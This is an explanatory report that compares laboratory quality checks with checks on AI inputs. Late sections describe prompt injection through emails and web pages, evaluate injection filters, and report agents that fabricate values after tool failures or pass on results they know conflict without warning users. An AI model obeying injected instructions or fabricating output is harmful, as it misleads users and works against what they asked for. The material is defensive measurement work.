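Laboratories also set plausibility limits to block values that no living patient could have, such as a potassium of 15 mmol/L. Other rules compare results from different tests on the same specimen. Potassium EDTA, a common tube additive, raises the measured potassium and binds calcium, so a very high potassium with a very low calcium suggests that blood from an EDTA tube got into the specimen.

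Intravenous fluid is harder to recognise. It gets into a specimen when staff draw blood through a line that is also delivering a drip. If a fraction m of the specimen is fluid, then for each test

measured value = (1 − m) × true value + m × value in the fluid

The table applies this to a specimen from a healthy patient with 10% contamination. All values are in mmol/L, and the anion gap is sodium minus the sum of chloride and bicarbonate.

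| Test | True value | With 10% saline | With 10% dextrose solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 140 | 141.4 | 126 |
| Chloride | 104 | 109 | 93.6 |
| Potassium | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Bicarbonate | 25 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Glucose | 5.5 | 5.0 | 32.8 |
| Anion gap | 11 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The glucose value reveals contamination with the dextrose solution, but every value in the saline column could belong to a real patient. The popular check for a negative anion gap does not detect saline contamination. Saline contains as much chloride as sodium, so diluting a specimen with it can shrink a positive gap but never make it negative.

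Spies and Farnsworth (2024), in *Impact and frequency of IV fluid contamination on basic metabolic panel results*, simulated contamination in 928,742 sets of results from a hospital in St. Louis. In specimens containing 10% saline, 51% of calcium results and 21% of potassium results would carry the wrong flag, such as "low" instead of normal. The hospital already used plausibility limits, delta checks and staff review, but the contaminated specimens that staff caught typically contained 18% IV fluid for dextrose solutions and 24% for other fluids.

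### Detectors for intravenous fluid

A rule from a team led by Baron flags specimens with a glucose above 44 mmol/L and an anion gap of 15 or less. The second condition avoids flagging patients in diabetic ketoacidosis, whose glucose and anion gap are both high. Lorde and colleagues report that the rule raised no false alarms and found 14 of 43 contaminated specimens with a glucose above 28 mmol/L. Of those 43 specimens, 19 were above the rule's threshold of 44 mmol/L.

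According to the mixing formula, if the patient's own glucose is normal, dextrose solution must make up about 14% of the specimen to raise the result above 44. The other 24 specimens contained less than that, so the rule could not have caught them. Even if the patient's glucose is 28, the solution must make up about 8% of the specimen, so the 43 did not include the mildest cases.

*Intravenous fluid-induced specimen contamination and detection strategies in clinical laboratories*, by Shean, Maucione and Spies, reviews other approaches, including a set of Canadian rules that check for the pattern each intravenous fluid leaves across several tests. In six months of live use, 92% of the rules' alarms were correct, but they flagged at most 0.07% of specimens. If about 1% of specimens are contaminated, as some experts estimate, the rules detected no more than one case in fifteen.

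A Spanish rule for detecting contamination from intravenous drips flags a specimen when most of 11 substances that drips do not contain have fallen by more than 20% since an earlier result from the same patient. It caught about 64% of contaminated specimens and flagged 5% of clean ones, so if 1% of specimens were contaminated, only about one alarm in nine would be correct.

Machine learning can detect milder contamination, but it raises more false alarms. One model mapped 2.5 million sets of results and marked the regions of the map where simulated contaminated specimens fell. Experts agreed with 78 of 100 alarms, and the laboratory had missed 58 of those 78. However, the model flagged only 3% of simulated specimens containing 10% saline.

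The same group then combined several models in *Prospective and External Validation of an Ensemble Learning Approach* (2025). The ensemble had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 99.3% on the group's own data, and 100% and 98.0% on another institution's. The reported Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines hits, misses and false alarms in one number, implies a positive predictive value of about 66% on the group's own data and only 15% on the other institution's. No definitive test for contamination exists, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been mild contamination that the expert reviewers missed.

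The clearest comparison of simulated and real cases comes from two American hospital systems. In *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026) trained a model for each system on blood counts, half of which they had altered mathematically to simulate dilution. The AUC was 0.98 and 0.99 on simulated cases, and 0.97 and 0.96 on 1,000 real counts from each system that experts had reviewed. The team set the alarm threshold so that at least 80% of alarms would be correct. At that threshold, the models caught 40% and 35% of the contaminated specimens, and about 81% of alarms were correct.

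These percentages are rough estimates because they come from small counts, 21 of 53 contaminated specimens in Utah and 13 of 37 in St. Louis, with eight false alarms in all. They still show that an AUC near 1 is a poor guide to how a detector performs at a usable threshold.

The models cannot stop a bad result from going out, because they also use the patient's next blood count to check whether values that dropped together have recovered, as they do after contamination. Only 38% and 46% of blood counts had the earlier and later results the models needed. The models are useful for measuring the problem afterwards. In 2024 they flagged 9,767 counts, all of which had gone into patients' records without a warning. Maucione and colleagues judged that 2,376 transfusions given after such counts were potentially unnecessary.

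The reported contamination rate of about 2% is the share of counts the models flagged. The models missed more than half the cases in the expert-reviewed sets, so the true rate is probably nearer 4% or 5%.

### Format, unit and range of a data record

The easiest checks to copy for a model are those on the form of a record. A *schema* lists the fields a record must contain, with the type, unit and permitted codes of each. The check compares every incoming record with the schema and then tests whether each number lies within set limits. Lastly, it can compare fields with one another, for example to confirm that the discharge date does not precede the admission date.

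A range check catches a wrong unit reliably only if the two scales do not overlap. The ranges in this table are examples.

| Field | Accepted range | The same range in the other unit | Unit errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body temperature | 25–45 °C | 77–113 °F | All |
| Glucose | 1–60 mmol/L | 18–1,080 mg/dL | Only values above 60 mg/dL |
| Adult weight | 35–250 kg | 77–551 lb | Only values above 250 lb |

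A range check can miss a dangerous unit error in glucose results. A reading of 40 mg/dL is severely low, but if the unit is lost, the model receives it as 40 mmol/L, which is extremely high and still within the allowed range. Requiring a unit field is therefore safer than relying on a range check.

Software can derive the rules for checking inputs from past data. *Data quality*, in Amazon's cloud documentation, describes a monitor that calculates a schema and statistics for each feature from a baseline dataset, then checks captured inputs in scheduled jobs. This works for sustained faults, but the model may already have produced its output by the time a job runs. To stop an isolated fault, the software has to check each record before the model processes it.

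Limits taken from past data also raise false alarms, which add up across features as they do on control charts. If a team uses the lowest and highest of 1,000 baseline values as the limits for each of 100 independent features, 18% of error-free records would fall outside at least one limit. Limits based on what is physically possible avoid this, but they miss errors that produce plausible values.

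There is less evidence on how well such checks work in operation than there is for the laboratory's checks. Of the 27 studies of embedded systems that Gopinath and colleagues reviewed, only five dealt with whether values conform to set rules, while ten dealt with unfamiliar inputs. If a record fails checks against other systems, one of the systems lowers the record's trust score before the model uses the record, but its developers had not validated the formula from end to end. In another study, a data quality score fell as prediction error rose, with a correlation of −0.95, but the researchers had added the noise to the data themselves.

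Screening single inputs would easily catch at least some real faults. At the Mayo Clinic, troponin results disappeared and a diagnosis table was restructured, and both faults changed the form of the data.

### Images of the wrong kind

Image models need their own checks, which a monitor for tabular data can't replace. The AWS service, for instance, can monitor an image model's outputs but not the images it receives.

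A first check can read the header, the block of text that a scanner attaches to each medical image, which lists the body part, orientation and pixel size. Comparing these with what the model expects is quick and exact, but the header may be wrong if someone chose the wrong body part on the scanner's menu. A second check examines the image itself, using simple calculations to measure brightness and sharpness, or a small network that has learned to recognise the expected body part or view.

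Such a network can be sensitive and still cause a lot of work by raising false alarms. In the FDA's control-chart study, the networks that recognised wrong-plane CT slices also flagged many correct ones.

Laboratories have also begun to use cameras to judge serum before it reaches the analyser. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a system that detected haemolysis with 97% accuracy on 21,000 specimens. This figure is hard to interpret because a system that passed every tube would be 96.7% accurate if 3.3% of specimens were haemolysed, the rate Bozkurt Yavuz and Tüner give as the upper end for routine blood.

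### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A network trained to recognise one wrong view may miss other faults. General out-of-distribution detectors are meant to catch any kind of fault by checking whether an input resembles the training data.

The simplest ones use the model's own confidence. A classifier calculates a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) ÷ [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + …]

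The detector raises an alarm if the highest probability is low. But the formula only compares the classes with each other. If a model that sorts chest X-rays into healthy and diseased receives a picture of a knee and calculates scores of 6 and 1, it reports a probability of 99.3%, because it has no class for images that are neither. Gopinath and colleagues also report that neural classifiers may assign high probabilities to unfamiliar inputs.

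Other detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, or how badly a network reconstructs the input. The team sets the alarm limit from fault-free data, for example at the distance that only 1% of fault-free inputs exceed. This fixes the false alarm rate as long as live inputs resemble those data, but it does not determine how many faults the detector will catch.

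Laboratories can use the same approach on sets of results. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe work by Farrell on finding unusual combinations of chemistry results when no single result breaks a limit. But unusual combinations often have a medical explanation. When a hospital put a detector trained to find specimen mix-ups into live use, it flagged 217 specimens, and the researchers reviewed the records of 23 of those patients. According to Lorde and colleagues, most of the alarms had causes such as dialysis.

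A haemolysis index is more useful than a general detector because it measures a known physical cause whose effect on each test is also known. At an index of 150 mg/dL, the Madrid laboratory withholds LDH, reports potassium and creatinine, and knows that a fresh specimen may solve the problem. An out-of-distribution score such as 4.2 shows only that the input is unusual, and the model may still handle it correctly. A general detector also passes a specimen with 10% saline, or a complete record from the wrong patient, because both resemble normal inputs.

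A model team could build something closer to an index the same way it would set an allowable error for a feature. It would add increasing amounts of one fault that occurs in practice, such as motion blur, to stored images. The team would set a separate limit for each of the model's outputs, because blur might ruin the detection of small fractures long before it affects the measurement of heart size. Each index would cover only one fault, so the team would still need a general detector for the rest.

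### Tool results and retrieved text

An agent's inputs are much harder to screen, because a wrong search result or calculation can be correctly formatted. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a database that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as the full set. The call succeeds, so there is no error message.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested whether language models spot such errors themselves, using simulated environments such as a file system and a travel-booking service. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, and in most runs one tool call went wrong. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout. In others the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

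| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct value | 26.8% |

The last row makes the middle one less impressive. If the agents would have complained about 26.8% of the wrong values without recognising the error, they recognised about 44%. If one tool result in 100 were wrong, only about 2% of the agents' complaints would concern a wrong result, so the complaints would be nearly useless as an alarm.

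Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, detected 9.3 percentage points fewer of the faults than their ordinary counterparts. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference. The models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were much less capable than the best available in October 2026.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the output of three tools and measured how often the wrong result ended up in the agent's final answer. The tools were a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that did arithmetic. The second column of figures covers only questions that the model could answer correctly without the tool. The last three columns cover six of the 14 models.

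| Tool | Wrong result adopted | Adopted despite knowing the answer | No extra instruction | Told to verify | Told to compare with own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 67.6% |
| Summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% | 39.0% | 35.2% | 29.3% |
| Arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% | 40.2% | 30.4% | 31.2% |

Four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, also adopted about half of the plausible wrong search results. In a further test, 12.6% of answers adopted a search result of the wrong kind, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor. A simple check that the answer to a "who" question is a name would stop that error, but not the name of a former chancellor, which is the sort of error that got through most often.

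The agents sometimes detected a problem but still passed on the wrong result. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong arithmetic result, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, and often contained the right answer. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a wrong result warned the user. So a measure of what agents detect, like Kraishan's, probably overstates how well they protect the user.

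Telling the model to verify a suspicious result with further tool calls slightly reduced errors and did not lower accuracy when the tools worked. The effect may have been small partly because a second search could return the same planted answer. Telling the model to compare results with its own knowledge worked better for search, but it lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 90.9% when the results were correct. If one search result in 100 were wrong, this instruction would prevent about one wrong answer in 1,300 questions and cause about one in 30. It would prevent more wrong answers than it caused only if more than roughly 30% of results were wrong.

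Labels from the tool's provider had a similarly small effect. Labeling a wrong search result as low-reliability reduced its adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%.

Failures are easier to fix when the agent can recognise them. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tool had failed gave a value anyway, or invented a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported the failure. A tool that returns an empty field should therefore also return an explicit error, as an analyser prints a flag instead of a number.

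A check for values that are present but wrong has to run between the tool and the agent. Kraishan recommends validating a value when it enters the agent's context. Software can compare the number of records returned with the total in the database, confirm the unit and date, and reject a fuel level greater than the tank's capacity. It can also repeat a calculation in a different program. For retrieved text, it can check the source and version and look for a second source that does not copy the first. Catching text that someone has planted to give the agent orders requires different filters.

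*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that between 6% and 26% of runs with a tool fault ended with the agent confidently presenting made-up information, usually because it had accepted bad data when it first received it. A second language model that based its checks on the tools' structured outputs reduced these fabrications and helped more runs recover.

A passed check can mislead an agent. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes how Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that did not test whether the reported locations were physically possible. The model took the tool's approval as proof that the evidence was consistent. Similarly, a normal haemolysis index is not evidence that a blood specimen is free of intravenous fluid contamination. Each check should therefore return a list of what it tested along with its verdict.

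A model's internal activity may indicate a wrong input better than its answers do. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of three open models just after the models had read an arithmetic result. The classifier separated correct from altered results almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.993 to 1.000, even though the models often then used the wrong number. The alterations were artificial and followed one formula, so the classifier may do worse on real tools' mistakes.

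## Inputs altered on purpose

Accidental faults don't depend on the checks. A clot forms in a tube whether or not the analyser can detect it, so a laboratory can measure how many clots a check catches this year and expect about the same next year. That expectation is less reliable for inputs altered on purpose, because the person altering them can react to the check.

### What the detection rates assume

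A measured sensitivity is an average over the kinds of fault in the test data:

sensitivity = sum over all kinds of (share of faults of that kind × probability of catching that kind)

Suppose a check catches 99% of common faults and 20% of unusual ones, and 5% of accidental faults are unusual. Its sensitivity to accidental faults is 95%. If a person deliberately produces only unusual faults, the same check's sensitivity drops to 20%.

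Many of the laboratory calculations depend on this average. The detection rates for control limits and CUSUM charts apply to a constant shift of a given size, and limits that move with the data can absorb a gradual change. Simulations of delta checks swap specimens at random, but a deliberate substitution is not random. The benefit of combining checks is also less certain. Two checks that each miss 10% of accidental faults, independently of each other, together miss only 1%, but if the same alteration gets past both, they may together miss up to 10%.

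False alarm rates are much more reliable when inputs are altered on purpose, because they depend only on sound inputs. Exact comparisons also remain reliable, because any change to a pinned tool description changes its hash.

### Validity tests for urine

Workplace drug testing is the main laboratory setting in which the person who supplies the specimen may want the test to fail. US federal agencies test about 275,000 urine specimens a year, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2023). The department has required specimen validity tests since 2004. It added them because donors were trying to subvert the drug test, according to the National Laboratory Certification Program's *An Introduction to Specimen Validity Testing in Workplace Drug Testing* (2025).

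Validity tests check whether a specimen is consistent with normal human urine. Laboratories measure creatinine, a waste product of muscle, in every specimen, and normally find at least 20 mg/dL. If the value is lower, they also measure specific gravity, the density of the urine relative to water. They test every specimen's pH, which is normally between 4.5 and 9, and look for oxidants, which can interfere with the drug test. The table gives the main official criteria.

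| Result | Main criteria | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Dilute | Creatinine from 2 to below 20 mg/dL, and specific gravity between 1.0010 and 1.0030 | If the drug test is negative, the donor gives another specimen |
| Substituted | Creatinine below 2 mg/dL, and specific gravity at most 1.0010 or at least 1.0200 | Without a medical explanation, it counts as a refusal to take the test |
| Adulterated | pH below 4 or at least 11, or nitrite (an oxidant) of at least 500 µg/mL | Without a medical explanation, it counts as a refusal to take the test |
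| Invalid | pH from 4 to below 4.5 or from 9 to below 11, nitrite from 200 to below 500 µg/mL, or creatinine and specific gravity that contradict each other | The test is void; without a legitimate explanation, the donor gives another specimen under observation |

The "invalid" category keeps laboratories from treating a doubtful specimen as proof of tampering. For example, a pH between 9 and 9.5 is more common in summer, when specimens get hot on the way to the laboratory. A filter that can only pass or block an input has no such middle category.

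The limits must also allow for honest donors with unusual urine. *Subpart F*, an earlier version of the US Department of Transportation (DOT) rules, set the creatinine limit for a substituted specimen at 5 mg/dL. DOT's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2003) describes a conference where doctors and toxicologists generally agreed to lower the limit because some people could naturally fall below it. The limit is now 2 mg/dL.

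The testing company Quest Diagnostics (2026) publishes the share of urine tests with each result. In the table, "Federal" means tests that federal rules require for safety-sensitive jobs.

| Result | Federal, 2021 | Federal, 2023 | Federal, 2025 | Other employers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 0.26% | 0.41% | 0.36% | 0.43% |
| Substituted | 0.014% | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Abnormal acidity | 0.009% | 0.008% | 0.007% | 0.005% |
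| Oxidants | 0.000% | 0.000% | 0.000% | 0.000% |

These figures count only what the tests detected. The share of substituted specimens rose almost sixfold by 2023 and has since fallen by three quarters, but the fall could mean either that fewer donors tried substitution or that laboratories caught fewer of them. The National Laboratory Certification Program reports that donors changed their methods as the tests improved. Even the zeros for oxidants mean little, because few laboratories maintain the specific methods needed to confirm an oxidant and most therefore report such specimens as invalid.

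Nobody can measure sensitivity on real donors, because a successful substitution looks like a normal negative result. The department instead sends certified laboratories prepared samples every quarter. The laboratories must identify at least 80% of the validity problems and must never report a substance that isn't there.

Collectors also send in blind samples, labelled with fictitious initials and mixed in with donors' specimens, so laboratory staff can't recognise them the way they can recognise ordinary control samples. A model team could likewise make its known-answer inputs look like normal traffic.

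### Chain of custody and split specimens

Much of the protection against tampering comes from how staff collect and handle the specimen. The collector checks the donor's photo identification and measures the specimen's temperature within four minutes. If the temperature is outside 32–38 °C, the donor must give a second specimen under observation, and both specimens go to the laboratory.

The collector then splits the specimen in front of the donor, with at least 30 mL in bottle A and 15 mL in bottle B, and puts a tamper-evident seal on each. From then on, a *chain of custody* records who handled the specimen, when and why. The laboratory rejects a specimen if its number doesn't match the form, or if the seal on bottle A is broken and bottle B cannot replace it.

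A laboratory may report a specimen as adulterated, substituted or invalid only after testing two separate portions of it. For most adulterants, the second test must use a different method. A doctor called the medical review officer then asks the donor for a medical explanation. If the finding of adulteration or substitution stands, the donor has 72 hours to ask for a test of bottle B at another certified laboratory. If that laboratory can't reproduce the finding, the medical review officer normally cancels both tests.

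### Prompt injection and how filters look for it

An agent that handles email receives the user's request and the text of the messages in the same context, so it may follow an instruction that a sender has hidden in a message (prompt injection). Web pages, calendar entries and product reviews can also contain hidden instructions.

An input filter examines each tool result before the agent reads it. Most filters are small classifiers trained on examples of harmless and hostile text. They give each result a score between 0 and 1, and if the score reaches a threshold, the system drops the text or stops the task. Another kind of filter, called a judge, uses a general language model to check whether the text is meant to make the agent do something the user didn't request.

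Like the laboratory detectors, a filter must do more than score hostile texts higher than harmless ones. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore also assesses whether a filter is usable at a threshold that blocks few legitimate inputs.

### Detection and false alarms in recent evaluations

In 2025 the company Mozilla.ai compared nine open filters on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, and concluded that one of them, PIGuard, was effective against hidden instructions. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested PIGuard and 14 other filters on tool results from two simulated agent environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu produced the harmless results by replaying the correct tool calls for each task without a language model. The hostile results contained instructions from public benchmarks.

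The table shows five of the filters. The first two columns of figures use each filter's standard threshold on harmless AgentDojo results. The last three give the share of injections caught when the threshold allows 1% false alarms.

| Filter | Harmless results flagged | Harmless tasks stopped | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
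| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which explains its high score on that benchmark. PIGuard responds to BIPIA differently than to the tool results it would screen in use, so in laboratory terms BIPIA is not commutable.

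A detector's false alarm rate on ordinary prose is also a poor guide to its rate on tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 3.8% of a mixture of emails, web pages and software documentation, but almost a third of the harmless tool results in AgentDojo. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a tool's confirmation that it had updated a password. An AgentDojo task involves three or four tool results on average, and one alarm stops the task, so the share of tasks stopped is much higher than the share of results flagged.

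The best results are encouraging but less certain than they look. Horizon-Labs raised no alarms on 339 harmless AgentDojo results, which is consistent with an underlying false alarm rate of up to about 0.9%. Liu also set the 1% thresholds using the same harmless results used for the evaluation, which favours the filters. Attackers who adapt to a filter lower its detection rate, so Liu treats all the measured detection rates as upper bounds.

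Other evaluations found filters that either miss most injections or flag too many harmless inputs. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), ProtectAI v2 missed 98.3% of one set of hidden instructions and 99.3% of another when its threshold was set for 1% false alarms. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that a filter from Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. In the same evaluation, a language-model judge's results depended heavily on how its question was worded. One version caught 11% of hidden instructions with 1.4% false alarms, and another caught 93% with 18.9%.

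*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested filters on harmless prompts about security topics. One filter flagged about a third of these prompts, even though its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was above 0.98 on ordinary test data. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to be difficult, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate on ordinary traffic, though an agent that works for a security team might read such text all day.

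### When one input in 10,000 is hostile

Suppose a filter has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and one input in 10,000 is hostile. In a million inputs, the filter flags 90 of the 100 hostile ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its positive predictive value is 90 ÷ 10,089, or about 0.9%.

| Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Hostile inputs caught per million | False alarms per million | Positive predictive value |
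|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Even perfect sensitivity hardly raises the share of alarms that are right. The false alarm rate must fall to about 0.01% before half of them are. To be reasonably sure of such a rate, a team would need to see about 30,000 harmless inputs in a row without an alarm. Liu's two sets of harmless tool results contain only 339 and 1,533.

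Most evaluations don't show how many of a detector's alarms would be false in deployment, because their test data contain far too many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed 11 evaluations of detectors that search records of an agent's actions for signs of a hijack. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data. One of the detectors they tested themselves had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, about one in 2,500 of its alarms would be correct.

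A team can raise the predictive value of its alarms by checking only the inputs that matter most. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for defences against impersonation, where calling back before a large transfer may be worth many false alarms. Suppose 1% of the million inputs can lead to a payment, and these include half of the attacks. Checking only those 10,000 inputs would catch 45 attacks with about 100 false alarms, a predictive value of 31%. The other 50 attacks would go unchecked, which is acceptable only if they can do little harm.

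### Provenance, second tests and limited effects

A chain of custody shows that the laboratory tested what the donor handed over, but not that the urine was the donor's own. This is why the National Laboratory Certification Program calls collectors the first line of defence. Records of where an agent's inputs came from have the same limitation, because a genuine customer email can contain a hostile instruction. For an agent, the nearest equivalent to the collector's role is to record who can write to each source, and to treat text that outsiders can edit as untrusted even if it arrives through the company's own calendar.

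Confirmatory testing only partly carries over to AI inputs. Testing a second portion of a urine sample can reveal a mistake in handling the first, but rerunning a classifier on the same text will normally give the same score, so a second check has to use a different method. Suppose two filters each had 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate, and their errors were independent. Among a million inputs, 100 of them hostile, requiring both filters to agree would catch 81 hostile inputs with about 100 false alarms. The predictive value, or the share of flagged inputs that are hostile, would rise from 0.9% with one filter to 45% with both.

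Real filters probably share many errors, especially if their developers trained them on similar data. A classifier and a language-model judge might share fewer. Liu's judges caught 54% to 78% of injections in the agent environments at a 1% false alarm rate, but Liu did not measure how well judges and classifiers work together. As in the medical review officer's interview, the system can also ask the user whether they wanted the action that the text requests.

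The biggest difference is that a hostile text can influence everything an agent does afterwards, whereas a substituted urine specimen falsifies one person's result. Some agent designs therefore keep untrusted text away from the component that plans actions. A team can also require approval before an agent that reads outside text sends money or files.

These restrictions work even when nobody recognises the attack, so they don't depend on a filter's detection rate or on how rare attacks are. Liu recommends using filters alongside such defences, not instead of them. The restrictions make an agent less useful, because one that can't act on instructions in an email can't carry out the legitimate ones either.

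## Holding, rechecking and releasing

An alarm protects a patient or user only if it changes what happens next. Many laboratories decide the response in advance with autoverification, in which software releases results that pass every rule and holds the rest for a person to review.

### From the analyser to the report

Suppose an analyser has measured a patient's potassium. Under the rules that Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics of the Croatian Society*, describe, the software releases the result if all of these are true:

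1. The record contains the patient's age and sex, since the normal range may depend on them.
2. The analyser has sent no error message, for example about a clot, too little serum or an expired reagent.
3. The latest control samples were within their limits.
4. The haemolysis, icterus and lipaemia indices are below the limits for potassium.
5. The result lies within the range that the laboratory has chosen for automatic release, and is not so extreme that a doctor must hear of it at once.
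6. The result is consistent with the others from the same specimen.
7. The change since the patient's previous result is within the delta check limit.

A failed control stops automatic release of that test for every patient, while most of the other rules stop only one result. The sixth rule can detect a tube that stood too long before anyone separated the serum, because the red cells use up glucose and leak potassium while it stands. A Turkish hospital laboratory holds results if glucose is below 40 mg/dL and potassium is above 6 mmol/L but the haemolysis index is low.

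Laboratories sometimes hold a result because someone has to act on it, even if it looks correct. For example, someone has to phone the ward about a dangerously high potassium level.

The two Croatian guidelines differ on what to do when the patient's previous result is too old for a delta check. In *Post-analytical laboratory work*, the software holds the new result. Under the 2025 checklist, the software should release it if it passes every other check. This saves work, but means that only the other rules can catch mix-ups in these patients.

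### How much passes, and what stops the rest

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing*, compared four sets of rules at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. HbA1c reflects a patient's blood glucose over the past two to three months. The four sets passed 79% to 84% of about 48,000 samples. Under the set with the highest pass rate, analyser flags held 0.33% of results, the delta check 1.09%, the limits 0.87%, and a comparison with the patient's fasting glucose 14.15%.

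The split between the last two is hard to believe. The upper limit was an HbA1c of 7.5%, the 90th percentile of the hospital's earlier results, so that limit alone should have held about a tenth of the samples. The total is probably more reliable than the breakdown.

At another Turkish hospital, Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues applied their rules to two million past results (*Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*, 2022). The pass rate was 77% when the limits were the normal range, 83% when they widened that range by the allowable error at each end, and 85% when they used the 2nd and 98th percentiles of past results. The specimens were the same each time, so a higher pass rate shows only that people have less to review. With the limits based on allowable error, results outside the limits accounted for 41% of the holds.

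Pass rates also depend on whether a laboratory counts results or tubes. Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, reports that the laboratory with the glucose and potassium rule released 71.1% of test results automatically, but only 21% of tubes had every result released. At that rate per result, if holds were independent, only 18% of tubes with five tests would pass completely. The low share of fully released tubes may explain why the time savings were modest. The median wait fell by 6 minutes for emergency tests and 12 for routine ones, and the share of results that missed the laboratory's time target fell from 6.4% to 5.8%.

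### Errors that rules and people miss

The most direct comparison is an old one, *Evaluation of LabRespond, a new automated validation system* (Oosterhuis, 2000), in which researchers altered 163 of 5,421 results and gave the full set to two programs and nine clinical chemists. LabRespond, which used statistics, caught 77.9% of the altered results, and the rule-based VALAB 71.8%. The chemists caught between 23.9% and 71.2%. LabRespond was better than VALAB at finding abnormal results that the researchers had changed to normal ones, which a simple limit check would miss.

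The programs had false-positive rates of about 83%, which presumably means that 83% of the results they rejected were correct. If so, LabRespond raised about 600 false alarms to find 127 errors. The chemists' rates ranged from 28% to 87%, so some of them wasted far less effort than the programs. Errors made up 3% of the test set, and at a lower, more realistic error rate, even more of the programs' alarms would be false.

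Most later studies instead measure how often people and software agree. Ünlü Gül and colleagues asked seven reviewers to judge 328 reports, of which the rules had released 255 and held 73. Each reviewer would have held between 6 and 45 of the released reports and released between 23 and 48 of the held ones. Nobody established which reports were wrong, so these are counts of disagreements, not error rates. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*, criticise the usual reliance on such agreement as subjective.

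Checking a small sample of released results gives little reassurance. In a trial described in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, the autoverification rules passed 4,540 specimens. Two senior technologists reviewed 151 of them and found no errors, which is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 2%, or about 90 of the 4,540 specimens.

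When staff review a model's predictions of specimen mix-ups, accuracy falls mainly because they miss real mix-ups. In *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence?* (2021), the model alone caught 90.6% of simulated mix-ups, but staff who made the final decision using its predictions caught only 73.7%. The staff saw only the predictions and the test results they were based on. A reviewer who can obtain new evidence, such as the specimen's blood group, is much better able to tell whether a mix-up occurred.

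A laboratory can test its rules without risk to patients by running them alongside the old procedure. In *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, the software evaluated live cases on separate computers while a technologist and a specialist still checked and released every report. Rimac and colleagues also recommend testing the rules with invented results just above, just below and exactly at each limit, and repeating these checks at least once a year and after any rule change. A model team could test its input checks in both ways before letting them block anything.

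### After a hold

When a delta check fails, *Post-analytical laboratory work* recommends that staff review the patient's diagnosis and treatment, retest both the new and the previous specimen, and look for haemolysis, clots and labelling errors. If none of this explains the change, they check the analyser. Each action can reveal only certain faults.

| Action | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
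| Repeat the measurement | A bubble or another passing analyser error | A mislabelled or contaminated tube |
| Inspect the tube | A clot, haemolysis, the wrong type of tube | A correct-looking label on another patient's blood |
| Call the ward | A transfusion, a drip, a new treatment | A mistake that nobody on the ward noticed |
| Collect a new specimen | Most faults in the first specimen | A continuing fault in the analyser |

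If the doubt remains, staff release the report without that result and add a comment explaining why and recommending what to do next. They can also revoke a result that has already gone out. They then tell the recipient why and keep the original on file.

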